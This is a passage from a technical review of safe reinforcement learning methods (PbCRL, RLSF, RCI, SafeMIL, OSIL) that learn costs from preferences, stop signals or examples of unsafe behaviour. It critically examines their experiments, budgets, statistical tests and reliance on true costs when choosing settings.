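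Li and colleagues justify the term by showing that the variance of the learned cost sets an upper limit on the size of the policy's cost gradient. A higher limit does not guarantee a larger gradient, but the term did help in their test on the Goal task. With a weight of $\zeta=0.001$, the final return was 23.4, compared with 20.7 without the term, at almost the same true cost. Halfway through training, the true cost was 18.4 with the term and 24.8 without it, against a budget of 20. A weight ten times as large reduced the final return to 6.5.

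The variance term also affects how wide the dead zone is relative to the learned costs. Doubling every learned cost increases the variance without changing the ranking or the set of policies that satisfy $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat C]\le 0$, but it makes a dead zone of 1 half as wide relative to the costs. A width that works with one setting of $\zeta$ may therefore be wrong with another.

### Where the true cost enters

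In the robot and driving tasks, a script generates every comparison and label from the true cost, and the learner learns about the budget only from the labels. Li and colleagues chose a different budget for each robot task, from 5 for the velocity tasks to 40 for the button-pressing task, Button. When they tried a budget of 20 on every task, the oracle baseline's return fell from 4.77 to 1.81 on Push and from 8.96 to 2.62 on Button. They concluded that a uniform budget makes the hard tasks uninformative. Choosing a budget for each task is a sensible way to design a benchmark, but it requires knowing what true costs the tasks produce. The same test also gives evidence in PbCRL's favour, because its average cost fell to 20.7 on Push and 19.1 on Button, which shows that its policies responded to the budget conveyed by the labels.

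The true cost also has a less obvious influence, through the training data. Each method had 20,000 queries. PbCRL used 2,000 on trajectories from its own policy and 18,000 on trajectories from PPO-Lag, the paper's name for PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost. PPO-Lag's adjustable cost weight tends to keep its episodes near the boundary that the learner has to find, so they resemble those a successful PbCRL policy would produce. A user without the true cost would have to start with trajectories from an untrained or unconstrained agent, many of them far over the budget.

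Li and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with such data, so the size of this advantage is unknown. Two of their other tests put some limits on it, because they show that the trajectories from the oracle baseline were not enough on their own to produce a safe policy. When they trained the cost model only on the offline data, the average cost was 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, over the budgets of 20 and 35. Adding the 2,000 online queries brought both within budget. When they kept both sources of data but set the dead zone to zero, the cost on Goal was 28.1, also over budget.

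The true cost may also have determined the width of the dead zone. The table shows tests of four starting widths, with average true costs in brackets. The accuracy of the cost model's predictions can be measured from labels alone.

| Width $\delta$ | Goal: return (cost, budget 20) | Goal: accuracy | Push: return (cost, budget 35) | Push: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.55 (28.05) | 84% | 4.15 (42.50) | 83% |
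| 0.1 | 24.79 (27.46) | 85% | 3.81 (40.26) | 85% |
| 1 | 23.41 (18.50) | 87% | 3.20 (34.86) | 86% |
| 2 | 22.51 (16.49) | 88% | 2.96 (30.91) | 86% |

The row for a width of 1 is identical to PbCRL's main results on these tasks. Li and colleagues mention no separate tasks or data for choosing the width. They call 1 the best choice because of its return, its true cost and its match to the true cost distribution. They may have chosen 1 before running the comparison, but their stated reasons include the true cost, so the Goal and Push results are best read as if the width was selected using it. Picking the best of several noisy scores also makes the winner look slightly better than it is, but the gap in cost between widths of 0.1 and 1 is too large for this to explain it.

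A user with only labels might have chosen a different width. Accuracy on Goal is highest at a width of 2, and accuracy on Push is the same at 1 and 2, though the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Choosing 2 would have reduced the return by 4 per cent on Goal and 8 per cent on Push and kept both policies within the budget, so choosing without the true cost might have done little harm. But accuracy at a width of 0.1 is only one or two points lower than at 1, and choosing 0.1 would have put both policies over the budget.

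The other robot and driving tasks are a cleaner test because the paper reports no comparison of widths on them. PbCRL's average cost was within the budget on all six: Button, three velocity tasks and two driving scenarios. If the researchers kept the starting width at 1 throughout, these results are good evidence that the setting carries over to new tasks.

### Results on Goal, Push and Button

All three tasks use the Point robot. The table gives average returns over five seeds, with average true costs in brackets.

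| Task | Budget | Oracle baseline (PPO-Lagrangian) | PbCRL | PPO-BT | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 (20.70) | 23.41 (18.50) | 24.26 (26.97) | 5.78 (8.20) |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 (36.17) | 3.20 (34.86) | 4.09 (41.85) | 1.07 (20.05) |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 (38.25) | 8.73 (37.51) | 9.01 (50.78) | −2.01 (4.26) |

On Goal and Button, PbCRL earns nearly as much reward as the oracle baseline at a slightly lower cost. On Push, it earns a third less. The oracle baseline exceeds the budget by 0.70 on Goal and 1.17 on Push. Both amounts are smaller than the variation between its runs, so it is close to the budget but not reliably within it. Li and colleagues call the oracle baseline an upper bound, yet PPO-BT earns slightly more reward on Goal and Button by incurring more cost. Unlike Chirra and colleagues, Li and colleagues compare averages with averages, which makes the percentages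 easier to interpret.

PbCRL also has a narrow margin on Push, where its average cost is 0.14 below the budget and varies by about 3 between runs, so perhaps half of its policies exceeded the budget. The results support the claim that the average cost over runs was within a budget that allowed up to 40 unsafe steps per episode. This is weaker than what Li and colleagues write in a summary for general readers, that their agents completed tasks "while strictly respecting safety boundaries".

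PPO-BT's true cost exceeds the budget by 20 to 35 per cent on these tasks. On Goal, its average learned cost is 0.12, so by its own measure it is almost exactly at its budget of zero. PbCRL's learned cost is slightly worse, at 0.50. A user who saw only the learned costs would have no reason to prefer PbCRL, and might deploy PPO-BT's policy, with 27 unsafe steps per episode, instead of PbCRL's, with 20.

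The dead zone was less useful in the velocity tasks. On Walker2d, PPO-BT stayed within the budget of 5, with a cost of 4.91, and its reward was 2,807, compared with 2,659 for PbCRL. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, PPO-BT had a higher reward than PbCRL but went over the budget, though by less than one unsafe step per episode. Underestimating the tail is evidently a bigger problem where one collision leads to others than where the robot only has to control its speed.

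### Why RLSF earned 5.78 here and 24.65 in its own paper

RLSF's return on Goal is less than a quarter of what Chirra and colleagues reported for the same robot and type of task, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Chirra and colleagues, Point Goal | Rerun by Li and colleagues, Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per label | 1 | A whole trajectory, according to the description |
| Amount of feedback | 7.9 million labels | At most 20,000 queries |
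| Budget | 40 | 20 |
| Oracle baseline's return | 26.16 (best seed) | 23.50 (average) |
| RLSF's return | 24.65 | 5.78 |
| RLSF's true cost | 35.08 | 8.20 |

Li and colleagues describe RLSF's feedback in the rerun as "trajectory-level segments" and blame RLSF's low return on the overestimates that such long segments cause. The query limit supports their description of the feedback, since 20,000 one-step labels would cover only 20 episodes.

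The smaller budget can explain only a small part of the difference. The oracle baseline still earned 23.50 with a budget of 20, about a tenth less than the best run with a budget of 40. On Push, both papers used a budget of 35, yet RLSF's return was 1.07 in the rerun instead of 2.68. On HalfCheetah, where Chirra and colleagues also used one label per episode, their RLSF agent earned 2,113 and the rerun's earned 2,084. So the rerun was probably done properly, and RLSF did badly on Goal because it lacked the detailed labels that its designers had found necessary.

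RLSF went wrong because its cost model overestimated the true cost. On Goal, its final policy had a true cost of 8.20, but the model estimated 89.52. RLSF had the true budget of 20, so the estimate was over budget by about 70 steps, and PPO-Lagrangian would have kept raising the cost weight until reward hardly mattered. According to the paper's main text, all the policies satisfied their learned constraints, but these figures contradict that for RLSF.

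The two methods may not have had equal amounts of feedback either. A PbCRL record contains one comparison and two labels. If each PbCRL record and each RLSF label counted as one query, PbCRL received three answers for every one RLSF received. PbCRL also had the oracle baseline's trajectories, while the paper describes its other methods as fully online. The rerun is therefore good evidence that RLSF handles whole-trajectory labels poorly on Goal, which Chirra and colleagues had already reported, but it does not show how PbCRL would compare with RLSF if both had one-step labels.

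### Measuring the distance between learned and true costs

To find out why the methods differ, Li and colleagues measured the 2-Wasserstein distance between the distributions of learned and true costs. For two lists of equal length, this is the square root of the average squared difference between values paired in sorted order. In the earlier example, functions A and B differ only in the last episode, by 105, so the distance is $\sqrt{105^2/5}\approx 47$.

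| Task | PbCRL | PPO-BT | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 16.8 | 42.7 | 68.1 |
| Push | 20.3 | 36.5 | 82.4 |
| Button | 44.3 | 78.8 | 165.5 |

On each task, the method with the smallest distance had the true cost closest to the budget. Accuracy was a worse guide. On Button, PPO-BT's cost model was slightly more accurate than PbCRL's (82 per cent against 80), yet its policy was far over the budget. The distance can therefore reveal an error that leaves the labels correct, which is the error the dead zone is meant to fix. But calculating it requires the true cost of every sampled trajectory, so researchers with a simulator can use it, but users who have only human judgements cannot.

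A cost model can have a small distance and still be wrong. The calculation sorts each list separately, so swapping the model's costs for a safe and an unsafe trajectory would not change the distance. The average learned cost can also differ from the average true cost by as much as the distance. If the distance is in units of true cost, the 16.8 on Goal therefore allows an error of most of the budget. The units are in some doubt because PbCRL's learned costs are centred on zero and the true costs are not. Li and colleagues normalise the costs for a plot but do not explain how they put them on a common scale for the distances.

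The driving results fit the explanation less well. On the blocked road, the distances were practically the same, 5.9 for PbCRL and 6.0 for PPO-BT, yet PPO-BT exceeded the budget and PbCRL did not. Something other than the overall shape of the distribution must have made the difference there.

Li and colleagues also measured the distance when some of the comparison answers were wrong. On Goal, it rose from 16.8 with no errors to 24.5 with 5 per cent errors, 36.8 with 10 per cent and 82.8 with 30 per cent. They do not report the returns or true costs of the resulting policies. The distance at 10 per cent is close to the 38.9 measured with perfect answers but no dead zone, and the policy trained without the dead zone had a cost of 28 against a budget of 20. So an error rate of 10 per cent might be enough to put PbCRL over the budget.

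### Shifting the budget by hand

If PPO-BT underestimates costs, an obvious remedy is to train it with a stricter budget. Li and colleagues tried this on Goal with budgets of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. They report that it lowered the true cost but gave a worse balance of reward and safety than PbCRL. Chirra and colleagues had instead raised the budget for RLSF, and on Car Circle the larger increases gave better results.

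The first of Li and colleagues' two objections to shifting the budget is that when feedback consists of comparisons and labels, the true limit is implicit in the answers, so a user has no number to lower. That is correct, but a user could still ask raters to be stricter, or require an average learned cost below −0.5 instead of below zero. It is hard to know how far to go, but choosing the starting width of the dead zone presents the same difficulty.

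Their other objection is that a shift moves the whole learned distribution without changing its shape. A simplified calculation shows how the dead zone differs. Suppose it raises the learned cost of every unsafe trajectory by the full $\delta$ and leaves the safe ones alone. The constraint then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat C(\tau)]+\delta\,\Pr{}_\pi(\text{unsafe})\le 0 .$$

A stricter budget adds the same safety margin for every policy, whereas the dead zone adds a larger margin for policies that often produce unsafe trajectories and none for a policy that never does. This could explain why PbCRL kept more of its reward on Goal. It also means that two policies with the same number of unsafe trajectories get the same correction, even if one occasionally has an episode with a cost of 140.

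## RCI, trained on stop signals in a fixed dataset

RLSF, TraCeS and PbCRL all collect new labels while the agent trains. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) study offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed set of recorded episodes and can neither act in the environment nor ask for more labels. Their learner's only safety signal is a stop, which ends an episode at the first unsafe step. Redistribution-based Cost Inference (RCI) turns each stop into costs spread over the steps that led up to it, then trains a policy on those costs.

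### From one stop to a cost for every step

The labeller, a script in these experiments, gives an episode a total cost $C(\tau)$ of 1 if it contains an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. It also deletes everything after the first unsafe step. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, then learns to predict the total from the states and actions. If $\hat C_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, the cost of that step is the change in the prediction,

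$$\tilde c_t=\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1},\qquad \hat C_0=0,$$

and the last step $T$ also receives the remaining error, $C(\tau)-\hat C_T$. The table shows two invented episodes of four steps.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped episode: prediction | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | |
| Stopped episode: cost | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 |
| Safe episode: prediction | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
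| Safe episode: cost | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2 | 0 |

The costs of the stopped episode form a telescoping sum, in which every prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$0.1+(0.3-0.1)+(0.7-0.3)+(0.9-0.7)+(1-0.9)=1 .$$

Step 3 gets the largest share because the network's predicted chance of a stop rose sharply there. In the safe episode, the predicted chance rose and then fell, so the later steps have negative costs. The technique comes from RUDDER, a method for delayed rewards. Gelo and colleagues caution that it captures statistical associations, so a step may get a high cost because it often precedes a stop, even if it did nothing to cause one.

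Deleting the end of unsafe episodes could let the network predict costs from episode length alone. The training loss given in the paper applies to the prediction only at the end of each recording. If all safe episodes run to the same full length, a network could predict every total correctly by counting steps, since any shorter recording must have ended in a stop. It would then put a cost of 1 on the first step of every episode, which gives the policy no information about danger. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from their tasks to prevent a similar leak. The costs that Gelo and colleagues plot rise as vehicles get closer, so their network evidently learned more than the length. Anyone reimplementing the method could avoid the risk by also training the prediction at earlier steps.

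The final stage uses BCQ-Lagrangian. BCQ, or batch-constrained Q-learning, considers only actions similar to those in the data, because value estimates for other actions are unreliable. The Lagrangian part adjusts a cost weight, as in PPO-Lagrangian.

### What the equivalence theorem covers

Gelo and colleagues prove that the new costs leave the constrained problem unchanged. Each episode's costs add up to its stop label, so every policy has the same expected total cost as before, and the same policies stay within the budget. The proof holds however inaccurate the network is, so it can't show that RCI has found the dangerous steps. If the network predicted 0.5 at every step of our stopped episode, the costs would be 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5, which also add up to 1. If it always predicted zero, the whole cost would stay on the last step.

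It also can't show that RCI has recovered the true cost of each step, because the total that RCI preserves is the stop label. Suppose one car comes too close to another for one step, and a second car would have stayed too close for 50 steps. A per-step cost would total 1 for the first car and 50 for the second, but both episodes end at the first unsafe step, so both get a total of 1. A budget on this label therefore limits the share of episodes with a violation, not the average number of unsafe steps.

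The equality also fails when the algorithm discounts later costs, because RCI moves cost to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the original stop at step 4 has a discounted cost of $0.9^3\approx 0.73$, while the redistributed costs have a discounted total of 0.82. The theorem uses undiscounted sums, but the paper's definition of the constrained problem and its training rule both include a discount.

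### Highway driving and a robot arm

In the first domain, a car drives on a simulated highway and earns more reward the faster it goes. A step is unsafe if the car comes within 0.2 units of another vehicle. In the second, a robot arm with seven joints reaches for a target, and a step is unsafe if the end of the arm enters a spherical hazard. Each dataset has 5,000 episodes. For the main highway test, half the episodes came from PPO agents trained on reward alone and half from random actions. None of the data came from an agent with access to the true cost, so RCI had no equivalent of the oracle trajectories that PbCRL received.

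Gelo and colleagues compare RCI with three agents that use the same offline algorithm:

- Reward-Only ignores safety and has an unlimited budget.
- Sparse trains on the original stop label, with all the cost on the last step.
- Hazard trains on the output of a classifier that predicts whether a step belongs to an unsafe episode and whether it is the stopping point.

They conclude that RCI cut violation rates roughly fivefold across the two domains. They show the rates, which appear to be shares of episodes, only as bars, and they do not name the baseline for the fivefold figure in their conclusion. The figure would fit a fall from 50 to 10 per cent or from 5 to 1 per cent, which would leave passengers facing very different risks. On the highway, the reduction held for data from PPO agents, from random actions and from the mixture. The comparison with Sparse is the most informative because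 both agents had the same labels and, by the theorem, the same constrained problem. RCI's advantage must therefore come from easier learning.

At the strictest budget, the highway policy stayed far from other cars and left the highway. The true cost counts only closeness to other vehicles, so leaving the road adds nothing to it.

Gelo and colleagues also tested two kinds of label error on the highway. They moved each stop by up to 15 steps in either direction and, in a separate test, reversed the safe-or-unsafe label of 20 per cent of the episodes. Misplaced stops affected RCI's violation rate less than they affected the rates of Sparse and Hazard. This is partly because moving a stop does not change the episode's total of 1. Moving it later may also have had no effect, since the recordings end at the first unsafe step. The researchers kept the budget they had selected with clean labels,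 which isolates the effect of the errors, but a user with only faulty labels would not have that budget.

None of the baselines trains on the true cost of each step, so the experiments can't show how much RCI lost by having only stop signals. They support the paper's conclusion that richer feedback is not a prerequisite for safe offline learning only in the limited sense that RCI improved without it. A baseline trained on the true cost might have been a weak comparison anyway. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested BCQ-Lagrangian with the true per-step cost on DSRL, the collection that Low and Kumar used for pretraining. DSRL holds over 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks, mostly generated by agents that trained on the true cost under various budgets. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks in their main table, BCQ-Lagrangian's average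 cost was 2.88 times the budget. An agent that imitated the safe trajectories averaged 0.60 times the budget, though it earned less reward.

### Why p = 0.35 does not show that return was unaffected

Gelo and colleagues used a two-sample t-test to check whether safety had reduced RCI's return on the highway compared with the unconstrained baseline. They report $t=0.9962$ and $p=0.3483$, and conclude that there was no statistically significant penalty. The p-value means that if the two methods had equal average returns, a difference at least this large would occur about 35 per cent of the time. It isn't the probability that the returns are equal, and a real loss could easily produce the same p-value.

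The reported numbers are consistent with a test on five results per method, which is too few to reliably detect anything but a large loss. Such a test would detect a true difference of one standard deviation of the results only about 30 per cent of the time, and a difference of about two standard deviations 80 per cent of the time.

A confidence interval makes the uncertainty easier to see. Call the observed difference $D$. Since $t$ is the difference divided by its standard error, the standard error is about $1.004D$, and the 95 per cent interval is

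$$D\pm 2.306\times 1.004D,\quad\text{or from about } -1.3D \text{ to } 3.3D .$$

If RCI's normalised return had been 0.05 lower than the baseline's, the data would be compatible with anything from a gain of 0.07 to a loss of 0.17. To show that return was unaffected, the researchers would need to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, then collect enough results to rule out a loss that large.

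### What data picked the reported policy

For each method, Gelo and colleagues tried five budgets and trained three policies per budget. They then evaluated the policy with the lowest violation rate over 1,000 episodes with ground-truth labels. The paper does not say what data they used to choose it. They may have run all 15 policies for 1,000 episodes and reported the lowest rate, or chosen one in earlier simulated episodes and tested it again on new ones. Either way, they would have used the true cost to select the policy. They may instead have ranked the policies using only the recorded data, which a user could also do.

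The budgets are also unclear. They are the 10th, 20th, 30th, 40th and 50th percentiles of the episode costs in the dataset, but every episode has a cost of either 0 or 1, so nearly all of these percentiles should be 0 or 1. A budget of 1 would allow a violation in every episode. The paper shows three distinct degrees of caution on the robot arm, so the researchers presumably calculated the percentiles from some other quantity, such as predicted costs.

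The main charts average over five seeds, although the protocol trains three policies per budget. If the five seeds are repeated tests of one selected policy, the error bars and the t-test account for random variation between tests but not between training runs.

### Lucky scores and unavailable choices

Picking the lowest of several measured rates makes the winner look safer than it is. Suppose all 15 policies violate the constraint in exactly 10 per cent of episodes, and the researchers measure each on 100 episodes. Let $F(k)$ be the probability that one policy has at most $k$ violations. The expected number for the best-looking policy is

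$$\sum_{k=0}^{99}\big(1-F(k)\big)^{15}\approx 5.2 .$$

Its measured rate is therefore about half its true rate. Running it for 1,000 fresh episodes would remove this bias, because the expected rate would again be 10 per cent.

If they had instead run all 15 policies for 1,000 episodes and reported the lowest rate, we would expect about 8.4 per cent. The bias from picking the lowest rate is much too small to explain a fivefold fall, and Sparse and Hazard also had five budgets to choose from. Reward-Only had no budget to vary, so it may have had only three candidates. In that case its lowest rate over 100 episodes would be about 7.5 per cent, and a method with 15 candidates would look almost a third safer even if all the policies were equally safe.

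Fresh episodes do not help a user who has no true labels for choosing a policy. Suppose the 15 policies have true violation rates of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30 per cent. A researcher with a simulator can find the policy at 2 per cent and confirm its rate on fresh episodes. A user who has to pick at random can expect a rate of 16 per cent. The researcher's figure is accurate, but it describes the best policy, which this user cannot identify. The same problem arose with the width of PbCRL's dead zone.

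A user with a reliable automatic monitor could run the 15 candidate policies and count the stops, but people use offline training largely to avoid such trials. If each policy commits a violation in 10 per cent of episodes, testing each one for 100 episodes would cause about 150 violations.

### Counting the trials

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) observe in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that most papers on offline reinforcement learning choose their settings by testing policies in the environment. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that papers report how many trial episodes they used to make this choice. They train 20 policies with settings drawn from a fixed range and record many episodes of each. They then simulate a user who chooses among eight of these policies after a limited number of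 trials, each of which gives the return of one episode. The score is the true average return of the policy the user chooses.

On one dataset for the Hopper robot, the user's choice at first became worse as the number of trials grew. Some policies had mediocre average returns but higher maximum returns than better policies, so a single lucky episode could make one of them look best. A policy that is safe in most episodes and disastrous in a few could mislead a user in the same way.

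Small tests are especially risky for this. Liu, Guo and colleagues used 20 evaluation episodes in their DSRL benchmark and averaged the results over three budgets and three seeds. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms by average cost, but if 15 policies each violate in 10 per cent of episodes, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one completes 20 episodes without a violation.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) evaluates the final policy, which avoids picking the best checkpoint from a training run. Its settings came from manual experiments guided by an automated search. If that search relied on simulated true costs, the settings were still selected using the true cost, even though the checkpoint was fixed.

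### Choosing from the recorded data

A user who can't run trials can try to estimate each policy's performance from the recordings, a task called off-policy evaluation. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, choosing the best policy is as hard as estimating a policy's performance. Without further assumptions, the number of episodes required can grow exponentially with the length of the task, because the recordings may contain few of the situations that a new policy would get into.

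They also tested several selection methods on recordings from two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, and none consistently did better than picking a policy at random. On simpler control tasks, where the recordings covered the behaviour of all the candidates, a standard estimation method did very well. By contrast, *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports reliable rankings even on difficult tasks, provided that researchers choose the learning algorithm and the estimation method carefully. But in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021), random selection was again a competitive baseline. *RAMBO-RL* (2022) finds that, for one algorithm, tuning in the environment gives better performance than a rule based on the size and stability of the value estimates.

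Most of this evidence concerns reward, where ranking policies correctly is enough. Checking a safety budget also requires accurate estimates of their costs. If every estimate is half the true cost, the ranking is still correct, but a policy with a cost of 40 appears to meet a budget of 25. Liu, Guo and colleagues make a similar point about training, where small errors that would hardly matter for reward can make a policy too risky or too cautious. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls off-policy evaluation of cost constraints highly unstable and avoids it. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tunes existing algorithms with a model of the environment learned from the recordings, but according to the paper, the performance estimates this produces are not expected to be accurate for algorithms in general. This method might help a user rank RCI's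 policies without showing whether any of them is safe enough.

### Choosing with held-out labels

Another option is to keep some of the feedback out of training and use it to make the choice. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming select training data this way. A model trained on comparisons scores every recorded trajectory, and the learner imitates those above a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers draw 200 trajectories at random and label each only by whether it exceeded its budget. They start with the top 15 per cent of scores and lower the threshold as long as a statistical test supports the claim that at most a quarter of the selected trajectories are unsafe. About 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories will fall in the top 15 per cent, and by my calculation the test passes there only if at most four of them are unsafe.

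The test limits the chance of approving a selection that is more than a quarter unsafe to 10 per cent.

With this procedure, the average cost was within the budget on 12 of 15 DSRL tasks. When Haroon and Fleming replaced the 200 labels with held-out comparisons, which can't locate the budget, the average cost was within the budget on only four tasks. The test approved a selection on four tasks, and on the others the learner used a cautious selection without a guarantee. A classifier trained on the 200 labels alone kept the average cost within the budget on 11 tasks, so the comparisons added little to the safety of the final policies.

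The guarantee covers only the training data, and a policy that imitates mostly safe trajectories can still be unsafe. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5 per cent of the selected trajectories exceeded the budget of 20, yet the policy's average cost was 58.9. An RCI user who tested the network on held-out stop labels would have a similar problem. The test could show how well the network predicts stops in the recorded episodes, but other policies produced those episodes, and the new policy may drive into situations they don't contain.

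Haroon and Fleming also froze all their settings and applied the method to five held-out Bullet Safety Gym tasks. The average cost was within the budget on all five. A user without the true cost could adopt settings fixed this way, although success on a new task would still depend on how closely it resembled the simulated ones.

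## SafeMIL and OSIL, trained on examples of unwanted behaviour

SafeMIL and OSIL need only a few examples of bad behaviour and a larger set of unlabelled recordings, whereas RCI needed a label for every recorded episode. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) and *OSIL* (2026) study offline imitation learning, in which an agent copies recorded behaviour instead of maximising a known reward. The recordings contain neither rewards nor costs. The examples of bad behaviour, called non-preferred trajectories, do the task well but break the safety constraint. The unlabelled trajectories also do the task well, but may or may not be safe. The researchers suggest that non-preferred examples often accumulate naturally, such as records of vehicle accidents, drivers running red lights, or toxic replies reported by chatbot users.

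### SafeMIL selects what to copy

SafeMIL trains a network $\hat c(s,a)$ to give risky steps a cost near 1 and safe steps a cost near 0. An unlabelled trajectory may be as bad as a non-preferred one, so comparing single trajectories is unreliable. SafeMIL therefore compares bags, which are random samples of $K$ trajectories from one of the two sets. The score of a bag $B$ is its average learned cost:

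$$\text{Score}(B)=\frac1K\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t).$$

Training with the Bradley-Terry formula then pushes the scores of non-preferred bags above those of unlabelled ones. This is a form of multiple instance learning, where labels apply to groups and the learner must work out which members are responsible for the label.

If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled trajectories is safe, a bag of $K$ of them contains at least one safe trajectory with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$. With $\alpha=0.1$, this is 10 per cent for a bag of one, 57 per cent for eight and almost 100 per cent for 128, the size used in the main experiments. Burnwal and colleagues conclude that the non-preferred bag has the higher score with the same probability, but their proof assumes that all non-preferred trajectories have similar costs. If those costs vary, one safe trajectory among 128 hardly changes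 the bag's average cost, so the method then depends on a clear difference between the average costs of the two sets.

The bags contain short pieces of trajectories, 10 steps long in the navigation tasks, because using whole trajectories would take more computation. On Point-Goal1, non-preferred trajectories have an average cost of 88 and safe ones 12. A single piece of a non-preferred trajectory may contain no unsafe step, but a bag of 128 such pieces has an expected total cost of about 113 if episodes last 1,000 steps. If half the unlabelled trajectories are safe, an unlabelled bag of the same size has an expected cost of about 64. Larger bags led to safer policies on Swimmer, but on Point-Goal1 bags of one and eight pieces led to marginally safer policies than larger bags did.

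SafeMIL trains the policy by behaviour cloning, which means learning to reproduce the recorded actions. It gives each unlabelled trajectory the weight $\exp(-\hat C(\tau)/\beta)$, where $\hat C(\tau)$ is the trajectory's discounted learned cost and $\beta$ is 0.5. A trajectory with a learned cost of 1 has about 55 times the weight of one with a learned cost of 3, so the policy mostly copies the trajectories that look safest. Because the discount factor is 0.99, a risky step 500 steps into an episode has less than 1 per cent of the influence on $\hat C(\tau)$ that it would have at the start.

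### OSIL adds a penalty to copying

OSIL learns its cost from pairs of five-step pieces, one from each set, and always treats the non-preferred piece as the more costly. A second loss trains the network to represent nearby steps of the same trajectory similarly. Without this loss, costs were higher on average over the six tasks, though not on Swimmer.

SafeMIL uses the learned cost only to weight recordings. OSIL also uses it to change the policy's actions. It trains a critic $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total learned cost that will follow an action, and minimises

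$$-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is a penalty weight, unrelated to the share of safe trajectories above. The first term copies all the unlabelled recordings, and the second lowers the expected cost from their starting states. Burnwal and colleagues derive this loss from a constrained problem with a budget $b$, but $b$ does not appear in the loss itself. They set the weight by the rule

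$$\alpha=\frac{\bar\alpha}{\text{average of }\exp\big(Q(s_0,a_0)-Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big)},$$

where $a_0$ is the recorded action. If the critic rates every action of the policy as 1 unit more costly than the recorded one, $\alpha$ is 2.7 times $\bar\alpha$. If it rates them as 1 unit less costly, $\alpha$ is 0.37 times $\bar\alpha$. The penalty therefore depends on how the policy compares with the recordings, whereas PPO-Lagrangian's depends on whether the policy exceeds a budget.

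The researchers used a $\bar\alpha$ of 0.01 for the velocity tasks and 0.005 for navigation, and found that results were sensitive to this value. A user without the true cost would have to choose it offline and would face the difficulties already described for RCI.

### The true cost sorted the trajectories

The non-preferred examples in these experiments came from DSRL, not from complaints or accident reports. Most DSRL trajectories come from agents trained on the true cost, and Burnwal and colleagues used the same cost to decide which trajectories were non-preferred.

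SafeMIL kept trajectories above a reward cut-off of 50 per cent. It labelled those in the top 25 per cent of total cost non-preferred and those in the bottom 25 per cent preferred, and discarded the rest. The learner received 50 non-preferred trajectories and 200 unlabelled ones, which were a mixture of preferred and non-preferred. OSIL included every trajectory above the reward cut-off in the unlabelled set, whatever its cost, and randomly sampled the 50 non-preferred trajectories from the top 30 per cent of total cost. The table gives the average true costs.

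| Task | SafeMIL: preferred | SafeMIL: non-preferred | OSIL: unlabelled | OSIL: non-preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 12.1 | 324.7 | 125.3 | 616.0 |
| Swimmer | 9.9 | 166.6 | 110.4 | 155.4 |
| Ant | 16.5 | 221.3 | 122.1 | 460.0 |
| Point-Circle2 | 12.0 | 255.1 | 130.2 | 248.0 |
| Point-Goal1 | 12.0 | 88.0 | 39.3 | 84.3 |
| Point-Button1 | 12.5 | 174.2 | 85.0 | 169.4 |

In SafeMIL's data, the non-preferred trajectories had costs 7 to 27 times as high as those of the preferred ones. OSIL, by the same researchers, criticised an earlier method, SafeDICE, for assuming that unlabelled trajectories have either a low or a high cost. It called this assumption often unrealistic, but SafeMIL's test data had that form.

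OSIL's data are harder to separate, with a ratio between 1.4 and 4.9. Some unlabelled trajectories cost more than some non-preferred ones, so the assumed answer to some comparisons is wrong. If "top 30 per cent" refers to rank, the answer would be wrong for about 15 per cent of comparisons between whole trajectories. Burnwal and colleagues found that treating every answer as certain did not harm performance.

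### Why complaints and incident records would be harder to use

Sorting by true cost covers every episode and selects the bad ones by the same quantity that later scores the policy, whereas people report only what they happen to notice. Suppose 80 per cent of complaints about a taxi service concern night journeys, but only 20 per cent of all journeys take place at night. A cost model could rank most complaints above most other journeys just by treating darkness as dangerous. Near misses that no passenger noticed would remain in the unlabelled set, where the agent would copy them. Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not learn to avoid behaviour missing from its examples, and that the examples can carry human biases.

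OSIL was also tested on Point-Circle2 with a simpler kind of error, in which random unlabelled trajectories replaced some of the non-preferred ones. With 20 per cent replaced, OSIL still did better than the other imitation methods, and its performance declined as the share rose to 50 per cent. It also declined gradually as the number of examples fell from 50 to 5. Neither this test nor the TraCeS tests with randomly reversed labels show what happens when one kind of danger is missing from the examples altogether.

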